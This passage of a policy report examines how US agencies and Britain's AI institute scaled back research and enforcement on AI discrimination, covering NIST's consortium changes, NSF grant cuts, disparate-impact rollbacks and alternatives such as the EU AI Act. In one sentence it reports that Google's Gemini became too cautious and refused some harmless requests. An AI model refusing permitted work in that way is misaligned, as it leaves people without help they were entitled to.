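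NIST tested only the algorithms that companies chose to submit, which may differ from the products police forces buy. It also tested only the software, while the wrongful arrests of Robert Williams and Randal Reid depended on what officers did with a match.

NIST made the test a continuing programme and in 2023 renamed it the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. In 2025 NIST was still publishing false positive rates by age, sex and region of birth. The programme is separate from the consortium that NIST has since reorganised, and the consortium's 2026 documents do not mention it.

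A comparable test of language models would be harder to design because there is often no correct answer to check their free-text responses against. NIST would most likely have attempted one through the consortium it set up in 2023.

### What the consortium first promised

The consortium brought together more than 280 organisations to work with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had created within NIST. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract that sets out what the member will contribute.

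NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), a notice in the Federal Register, invited experts in 17 fields, including "AI Fairness". It also listed nine planned tasks, such as authenticating digital content and writing guidance on testing, but none concerned discrimination. The closest was a plan to study how people make sense of AI in different contexts. An earlier version of the consortium's public page added a general aim of understanding AI's impact on society and the economy.

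The December 2023 agreement repeated the 17 fields and set up five working groups on risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability testing, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), and safety and security. The text does not mention discrimination by gender, race, age or wealth. Members could have studied discrimination as part of risk management, but the agreement did not require them to.

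### The March 2025 agreement

Will Knight reported in WIRED in March 2025 that NIST had sent members a new agreement. According to WIRED, the previous agreement had encouraged them to help find and fix discriminatory behaviour related to gender, race, age or wealth inequality. The new one dropped AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills NIST expected of members, and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias".

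Public documents confirm only part of this. "AI Fairness" was on NIST's list in 2023 and is no longer there, but neither the November 2023 notice nor the December 2023 agreement contains the passage on gender, race, age and wealth. NIST may have added it in a version issued between December 2023 and March 2025, which would make WIRED's account correct, but no public copy confirms this. Evidence for the demand to reduce ideological bias also comes from press accounts of the agreement, though the demand closely matches President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which, as Smith notes, called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

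Some later accounts go further than WIRED's. Biometric Update reports that NIST told its partner scientists to remove any mention of safety, fairness or responsible AI from their objectives. The public documents show only that NIST removed these fields from a list of the expertise it wanted.

In February 2025 the administration targeted the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees, who made up most of the staff because the institute was so new (Axios, 2025). *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reported that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners by April. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year.

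The centre still measures one kind of bias, political slant in models' answers. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan told it to check Chinese models for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In September 2025 the centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading party narratives four times as often as the American models it used for comparison. This test does not show whether a model treats users or applicants differently by race or sex.

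### The consortium in 2026

On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and called for new members. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes this as part of the administration's continuing shift in approach. Existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amended agreement.

By October 2026, the list of expertise that NIST wanted from members had shrunk from 17 fields to 11:

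| Change since 2023 | Fields |
| --- | --- |
| Removed | AI fairness; AI safety; responsible AI; trustworthy AI; red-teaming; human–AI teaming and interaction; socio-technical methods |
| Added | Security vulnerabilities |
| Kept | Data and documentation; metrology (the science of measurement); governance; system design and development; system deployment; testing and evaluation methods; explainability and interpretability; workforce skills; psychometrics; economic analysis |

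Dropping socio-technical methods may matter as much as dropping fairness as a topic. Researchers use these methods to study a system together with the people and institutions that use it, and much of the harm in policing and welfare arose from that use. The new list does not exclude research on discrimination, because a researcher could still apply under testing methods or psychometrics.

NIST also changed its description of what the consortium's methods are meant to promote:

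| Date | Purpose of the consortium's methods |
| --- | --- |
| November 2023 | "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" |
| May 2026 | "the development and use of AI" |
| October 2026 | "the development of super intelligence (SI)" |

The last change follows Trump's September 2026 order that federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). NIST now uses the new term for ordinary AI systems, so the wording does not mean that the consortium has turned to machines that surpass human abilities.

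One of the consortium's six task groups, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, will work with IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* lists the group's subjects as misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, and its goal as reliable use of language models "for intelligence analysis". The published description does not mention demographic groups, though an analyst might well want to know whether a model misjudges people by nationality or religion.

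Other groups have broader aims that could include discrimination. One will identify gaps in the methods for evaluating AI, and another will support a NIST programme that assesses AI's risks and impacts. A third will write templates for documenting models and datasets, and these templates could include results by race or sex. NIST expected work to resume "in earnest" in August 2026, so the groups have had little time to produce results.

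In July 2026 NIST also launched the AI Technology Evaluation platform. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), it will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. A platform like this would suit a discrimination audit if developers could not see the test cases and so could not train their models to pass them.

### What members may say

The amended agreement gives members one approved statement about the consortium. The statement describes methods for "innovative and secure" AI and includes a disclaimer that NIST does not endorse products. NIST tells members that "any further public statements should not be made" and warns that it will act if they go beyond the approved text. Members may share other material about the consortium on social media only if it comes from NIST.

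Consortium members who plan to publish an outside piece, such as an opinion article, must first send NIST the draft for review and clearance. The instruction does not limit this to articles about the consortium, though the surrounding rules suggest that NIST means only those. An ordinary reason for such rules is to stop companies from advertising their membership as a government endorsement. But even if the rule covers only articles about the consortium, a university would need NIST's permission to argue publicly that the consortium should study discrimination. In 2023 NIST had promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent".

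### The risk framework

The AI Action Plan had a more direct effect on the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) says that AI can worsen inequitable outcomes without proper controls, but can reduce them if those controls are in place. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, the last of which is that the system is fair and its developers manage harmful bias.

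The action plan told NIST to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The framework asks organisations to prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion in their workforce when they manage AI risk. It separately asks them to evaluate systems for fairness and bias and document the results. NIST could delete only the first request. But the framework also explains fairness partly in terms of "equity", so a broader edit could remove much of the guidance on discrimination.

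NIST is still revising its *AI Risk Management Framework*, and the framework's web page offers the 2023 version with a notice saying so. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a companion guide on "Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure". It kept the word "trustworthy" there although it removed the word from the consortium's list, so a change of vocabulary in one document is a poor guide to the agency's work as a whole.

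The framework is voluntary, but its contents can have legal effects. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives companies a defence if they substantially comply with the latest version of the framework's companion guide on generative AI. The 2024 version of that guide lists harmful bias among 12 risks. If NIST removed that entry, a company could qualify for the defence with less attention to discrimination, and the Texas legislature would not have to vote on the change.

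### Britain's change of remit

The British government was more open about moving away from bias. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a focus on national security and crime. According to Tech Policy Press, the government announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would instead study the most serious risks from the technology. Fortune (2025) says the institute also gave up work on disinformation, which the quoted sentence does not mention.

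In February 2024 the institute described a small test of whether language models gave different career advice depending on a person's sex and class. Class is one of the traits that academic audits of hiring have mostly neglected, so even a modest government programme could have added to the evidence. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the institute's work would not change under the new name. Bias had been a minor part of that work, so his statement may be broadly accurate even if the institute has stopped researching discrimination.

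The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* interprets the new remit as limited to harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Discrimination by software rarely fits that description. For example, pymetrics' models could have an adverse impact on Black applicants without anyone at the company or its clients intending harm.

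The narrower remit is defensible because an institute with limited staff has to choose, few other bodies can test whether a model helps people build weapons, and Britain already has equality and data protection regulators. But the institute can examine some models before their release, which those regulators generally cannot. Adding a set of paired applications to tests it already runs would cost relatively little.

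### The administration's case

The White House's AI policy prioritizes innovation, national security and competition, according to Axios. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". But the administration was not hostile to measurement itself. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI at his confirmation hearing, Fortune reports.

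It complains specifically that developers and officials have used "fairness" to build political views into AI. The best-known example is from February 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of Black and Asian people as German soldiers of 1943, and of women and non-White men as popes and American founders. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

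Google had been trying to correct the tendency of image generators to exaggerate stereotypes about who does which job. The result was inaccurate and is a clear example of overcorrection. It is weaker evidence against public research on fairness, because Google made the change itself and NIST's consortium had begun work only the month before.

In July 2025, on the day the action plan appeared, Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It cites the Gemini pictures and sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. A model must give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty, and its developer must not deliberately build in partisan judgements. The order does not regulate models sold to anyone else.

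The order also lists what it objects to, including distorting facts about race or sex, altering how often different groups appear in a model's output, and discriminating by race or sex. Few fairness researchers would defend distorting facts or discriminating. But the list also includes concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Experiments can test whether a model treats otherwise identical applicants of different races differently without mentioning race in its explanation, as Karvonen and Marks did. A vendor or agency that read the order broadly might avoid such experiments because they are described in terms like "unconscious bias".

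The argument from equal treatment is more substantial. Its supporters say that the law protects individuals, and that an employer who adjusts a model until two groups have the same selection rate is judging people by race. Title VII already forbids employers to adjust test scores by race. The name-swap audits give the argument some support, because most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured applicants with Black names. If post-training caused those gaps, developers have replaced equal treatment with a preference, as critics of "woke AI" suspect.

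However, fairness researchers found those gaps using the methods that the term "AI Fairness" referred to on NIST's old list. An agency needs a name-swap audit to find out whether a vendor's model favours one race, whichever race the agency is worried about. The equal-treatment argument therefore supports objecting to some remedies and rejecting selection rates as the measure of fairness, but it doesn't support ending the tests.

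### The researchers' reply

On 21 March 2025 researchers released the Scientific Consensus on AI Bias, a statement affirming that AI "can exacerbate bias and discrimination in society". This is compatible with the small and reversed gaps in recent hiring audits, because it does not imply that every model discriminates, or always against the same groups. The signatories also point out that policymakers of both American parties have relied on research on AI bias for nearly a decade.

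Smith argues that many of the problems are product faults unrelated to ideology. In Smith's study of ChatGPT, replies to non-standard varieties of English scored 9% worse for comprehension, 15% worse for condescension and 25% worse for demeaning content. Misunderstanding a customer is a defect whatever one's politics. Smith adds that fewer women than men say they trust generative AI, and links this to lower use, so unresolved bias could slow the adoption the administration wants.

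This reply is strongest where there is a correct answer, as in comprehension or face matching. It is weaker for decisions such as bail and hiring, because the COMPAS dispute showed that people can agree on every figure and still disagree about which measure defines fairness. Officials are entitled to make that choice, which is partly political, but they can do so only if someone has first measured the error rates and selection rates.

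Smith advises state governments to identify the likely biases in each AI tool they use, audit the tool, keep a person involved in its decisions, and sometimes decide against using it. States can do this for software they buy, but they would find it much harder to repeat NIST's face-recognition test, which depended on millions of federal photographs and the cooperation of 99 developers.

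## What the withdrawal cost

NIST's consortium had never promised a project on discrimination, so nobody can name a study that was cancelled when its agenda changed. The documented losses came from other agencies. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, ended grants early. Federal agencies also stopped enforcing rules that gave companies a reason to look for unintended discrimination. Most claims about wider damage are still predictions.

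### The Fairness in AI programme

NSF and Amazon jointly funded university research on fairness in AI, with grants announced in 2020, 2021 and 2022. NSF and Amazon each planned to contribute about $10 million over the three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). Amazon Science says that Amazon took no part in selecting the grants.

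The 2022 round offered 13 projects up to $9.5 million in total, or about $730,000 each. NSF's list includes a University of Illinois team that planned to make speech recognition more inclusive, a Bowling Green State University team that studied risk scores in juvenile justice, and a University of Maryland team that worked on AI in graduate admissions. The programme's output is harder to establish because the announcement describes plans, and the results are scattered across years of separate papers, many of which probably had other funders too.

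The programme's last call for proposals closed on 3 August 2021, more than three years before President Trump returned to office. The 2025 cuts could therefore remove only the unspent part of grants that NSF had already awarded.

### What NSF cancelled

NSF announced new priorities on 18 April 2025 and ended awards that did not fit them, including awards on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and on misinformation. Early counts of the cancelled grants differ. Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) reported around 430, worth $328 million. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting operation, announced 701 cancelled "DEI grants" in a post on 26 April, quoted in NTD's *DOGE Says US National Science Foundation Canceling Over $325 Million*. DOGE put the savings over two weeks at more than $325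 million.

The cuts continued in 2025, when NSF and the National Institutes of Health terminated or froze more than 3,800 grants with about $3 billion unspent, according to Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025*.

None of these counts separates research on AI discrimination from other research, so its share of the loss is unknown. If NSF had cancelled all 13 of the Fairness in AI programme's projects from 2022 before they spent any money, they would have made up about 3% of the $328 million. But NSF also funded fairness research outside that programme, so the true share could be higher.

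At least one cancelled project concerned AI and bias. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* mentions a computer scientist who was studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. The work closely matches, and may be, the University of Connecticut's Bias Reduction in Medical Information project from the 2022 round.

Researchers could not easily predict which grants were at risk. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant for research on AI literacy more than a year before it was due to end. She told Miller and Zimmer (2025) of the New York Times that, of her three grants, this was the one she had thought was "totally safe".

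The new priorities still allow some research on discrimination by AI. NSF (2025) rules out projects with "more narrow impact limited to subgroups of people based on protected class", but permits research on protected characteristics when they are "intrinsic to the research question" and the work fits the agency's priorities. An audit that compares Black and White applicants meets the first condition because it cannot be done without considering race. NSF decides whether it meets the second, and researchers whose grants it ends on these grounds cannot appeal to the agency.

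In June 2025, a federal court in California ordered NSF to reinstate some awards. NSF's guidance on the order does not break them down by subject, so the number of fairness grants among them is unknown. Restoring the money does not undo the interruption, and the same guidance includes answers to questions about lead researchers who had left their universities and projects that had fallen well behind.

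### Who chose the grants

Records released in October 2026 show that people outside NSF helped choose which grants to end. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) describes messages from April and May 2025 that Democracy Forward, a legal group that often sues the administration, obtained through a freedom of information request. Zachary Terrell, a DOGE affiliate working at NSF, appears to have recommended ending grants from programmes that Congress required, and to have used a list from the Florida governor's office. On 19 May he wrote that the White House had "just sent me a list of misinformation related grants that should be terminated".

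In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the White House was not involved in which proposals NSF funds. After the records came out, a White House spokesperson said that Kratsios had spoken only for his own office, and that DOGE had given agencies guidance in line with Trump's order against DEI programmes.

The records are strong evidence that officials chose grants by political priority and not by scientific review alone. They are weaker evidence about fairness research, because the White House list concerned misinformation and its contents are hidden in the released copy.

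### The case for the cuts

Supporters of the withdrawal argue that NSF had drifted from science into politics. *Gravy Train Ends* (Stepman, 2026), an opinion article in the Daily Signal, cites a count by the nonprofit DeepAudit, which found that the share of NSF awards containing "DEI language" had fallen to its lowest level since 2001. Stepman sees this as a return to the agency's mission. NSF itself argues that its projects should not favour some groups at the expense of others, and that public money should create opportunities for all Americans.

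That argument applies most directly to grants that recruit people from particular groups into science. An audit of a hiring model doesn't recruit anyone, and it could just as easily find a bias against White men. DeepAudit's method counts words, which makes it a poor measure of how much research on discrimination has stopped, because a researcher could drop the word "equity" from a proposal and run the same experiment.

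A better argument for cutting fairness research is that AI companies profit from their products and can afford to test them. Amazon's contribution shows that a company may be willing to pay. But a company that funds research alone can steer money away from questions that might embarrass it, which Amazon could not do because NSF chose the projects.

### The report that NIST did not publish

In October 2024 a few dozen researchers spent two days trying to make AI systems misbehave, in an exercise that NIST helped organise. WIRED reported in August 2025 that they had found 139 new ways to do so. They had also found parts of NIST's guide to generative AI too vague to use. A report on the exercise was ready near the end of the Biden administration, but NIST never released it. WIRED's anonymous sources said NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming administration.

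The loss is well documented, but its connection to discrimination is not. WIRED's examples were misinformation, leaks of personal data and help with cyberattacks. The NIST guide lists harmful bias as a risk, so some participants may have tested for it. Even if none did, the report's criticism of the guide would have been useful, because companies testing for bias need to know which of the guide's instructions work.

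### The order against disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, whose stated aim is to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' critical analysis, *Trump’s Executive Order*, explains that the order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order also pushed agencies to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift settlements already in force.

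In employment, the Justice Department and the EEOC stopped using disparate impact theory in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the EEOC's guidelines binds all federal agencies, though it is not a court ruling, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026). The EEOC planned to rescind parts of the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, and projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. According to National Law Review, the EEOC says the change would not affect how other agencies interpret the guidelines.

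The EEOC is also giving up data. On 8 December 2026 it voted 2–1 to end the yearly reports in which large employers state the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers in each job category. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) says the agency had used this information for six decades to look for signs of discrimination. The reports could show that a company employed far fewer Black engineers than similar companies did, which is a reason to examine how it hires. Because they cover workers and not applicants, they could never show whom a screening tool rejected.

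The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's April 2026 rule against disparate-impact claims also made it harder to bring claims that a lender discouraged people from applying, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The bureau's supporters say it had previously stretched the credit statute beyond its wording. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) criticises the old approach for relying on statistical theories without proof of what caused a gap. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had already removed disparate impact from its guidance and paused its fair-lending examinations until early 2026, according to Cooley's *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement*. The pause is a documented loss of measurement, because examiners would otherwise have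 looked at lenders' records.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) prioritized claims of intentional discrimination and withdrew earlier guidance. In January 2026 it proposed to remove all its regulations on disparate impact, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. The tenants who sued SafeRent relied on private lawyers, but tenants who cannot find a lawyer depend more on agencies like HUD.

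Another change could affect police forces and hospitals. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations (*Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations*, 2025). The department reviews other agencies' Title VI rules, so the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program expects more agencies to follow. If a health agency did, it could no longer use its disparate-impact regulations against a hospital model like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which was not given the patient's race.

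### Why companies may measure less

The main legal benefit of an audit is to reduce the risk of a claim, so an audit is worth less to a company when federal agencies stop bringing disparate-impact claims. Suppose a company faces a 4% chance each year of a disparate-impact claim that would cost it $10 million, and an audit would halve that chance. The audit is then worth $200,000 a year. If half of the risk came from federal agencies, their withdrawal cuts the audit's value to $100,000, and a company that pays $150,000 a year for it would save money by stopping.

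There is little evidence that companies have stopped auditing. Labour economists told Bloomberg Government that they had seen fewer new clients for broad audits "in recent years", which may mean that the decline began before 2025. Others saw little change. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer who advises employers, tells clients that courts are unlikely to hear cases about today's decisions before Trump leaves office. A later administration could bring back the old approach, so a company that stops keeping records now may eventually need them to defend itself.

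The new policy also gives employers a different reason to measure discrimination. The EEOC has encouraged White men to bring discrimination claims, and one economist reported growing interest in analyses that combine race, sex and age, including some of White men specifically. An employer worried about those claims would want to know whether its language model favours applicants with Black names, as most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested did. But it might test only for that kind of gap, and it has no duty to publish the results.

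### What can fill the gap

A replacement for public research would need access to company data, test standards that auditors share, and the ability to repeat the same measurement for years. NIST's face-recognition programme comes close to meeting all three, because developers submit their software and NIST keeps testing it on large sets of photographs. The table compares the main alternatives.

| Source of evidence | Company data | Shared standards | Repeated measurement |
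| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University research | Only if a company agrees | Each team designs its own test | Depends on grants and on old models staying available |
| Company research | Full access | The company chooses | Possible, but the company decides what to publish |
| Colorado's new law | Records that companies must keep | No required bias test | Records from 2027 |
| Private lawsuits | Through court orders, one case at a time | Legal tests of disparate impact | Usually ends with the case |
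| EU AI Act | Regulators can inspect high-risk systems | In preparation | Monitoring duties from December 2027 |

Universities can most easily take over name-swap audits, because anyone who can pay for access to a model can run one. Universities are much less able to study employers' real systems, because they cannot compel vendors to share records. Pymetrics gave its records to Bommasani and colleagues voluntarily.

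OpenAI could study real ChatGPT conversations, which no outside researcher could have obtained, but outsiders cannot check its results. Companies can also fix the faults they find in their own models, so a decline in their testing could do more harm than a decline in published papers.

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required much more. It would have given developers and users of AI a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and required employers to carry out impact assessments and annual reviews. The act drew industry criticism and a federal legal challenge, according to Lowenstein Sandler. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the original act was due to take effect (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The replacement drops the duty of care and the requirement for risk management programmes, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

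The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires notice, disclosure, record-keeping and human review, Proskauer reports. Companies must explain AI-assisted decisions to the people affected, and a developer and its client cannot use a contract to shift responsibility for discrimination claims, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). An explanation may help someone correct a mistake in their own file, but it will not reveal a disparity between groups, because that requires comparing the groups' selection rates. The 2024 act never took effect, so its repeal prevented future assessments rather than ending existing ones.

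Private lawsuits can force a company to hand over evidence, but as the Workday case shows, a court may let it withhold its own bias tests. The lawsuits also depend on disparate impact, a doctrine that the Supreme Court established in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971 and Congress later wrote into Title VII. Lawyers told Bloomberg Government that the Justice Department's opinion lays the groundwork for asking the Court to reconsider the doctrine. If the Court struck it down, private claimants could no longer use it either.

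### How far the EU AI Act can help

The EU AI Act imposes the broadest duties of the alternatives. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, make their systems keep logs, and monitor them after sale. Regulators can demand documentation and, where necessary, the training and test data. The Act also applies to American companies that sell such systems in Europe.

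These duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for systems used in hiring, education and credit. An amendment in force since 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report (2026) says the delay gives Europe's standards committee time to finish technical standards on how providers can comply. National regulators gained their enforcement powers in August 2026, but some countries had not yet set up the authorities that would use them.

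The standards could become the shared test methods that American research now lacks, though it is too early to know how specific they will be on discrimination. Even under good standards, a vendor could pass a test based on European applicants and still disadvantage Black Americans, whose names, schools and careers differ from those in the test data. The Act also does not require companies to publish selection rates by group, so much of the evidence may stay with the companies and their regulators.

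### Research that nobody did

The largest loss may be the studies that nobody carried out, but it is also the hardest to measure because they left no results to count. Predictions tend to cover science as a whole, not research on AI discrimination specifically. For example, Grawert (2026) warns in *The Cost of the Trump Administration’s Attacks on Research Funding* that the cuts could set back technology, health care and the economy by decades.

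Much of the best evidence appeared after the cuts, including the pymetrics study, the 14-model name-swap audit and the comparison of models before and after post-training, all from 2026. This is a good reason to doubt that the research has collapsed, and it suggests that some of the work no longer needs much public money. But the cuts may have done harm that isn't visible yet, because research takes years to appear. The pymetrics study used records that end in 2022 and came out four years later. If other projects take as long, the effect of grants lost in 2025 won't be clear until about 2029.

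The closure of NSF's social science directorate may be a larger loss than the cancelled grants. In November 2026 scientists and scientific societies sued over the closure of the directorate, which provides nearly two-thirds of federal funding for basic academic research in the social, behavioural and economic sciences, according to Raw Story's *Trump admin sued over 'crushing blow' to science* (2026). The directorate helped to run the Fairness in AI programme. Correspondence audits came from economics, and tests of implicit bias came from psychology, so the closure could affect researchers who develop new methods as well as those who apply them to AI. Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit* describes the phase-out as impending, so most of this damage is a prediction.

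NSF returns proposals that do not fit its priorities without completing their review, though some had already received written reviews from experts, according to its guidance. Congress could ask for a count of the AI fairness proposals among them, with their scores, which would give a minimum figure for the research that the new priorities prevented. Zoe Lofgren, the Democrat expected to lead the House science committee, has said the committee has "a lot to cover" on the research cuts, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026).
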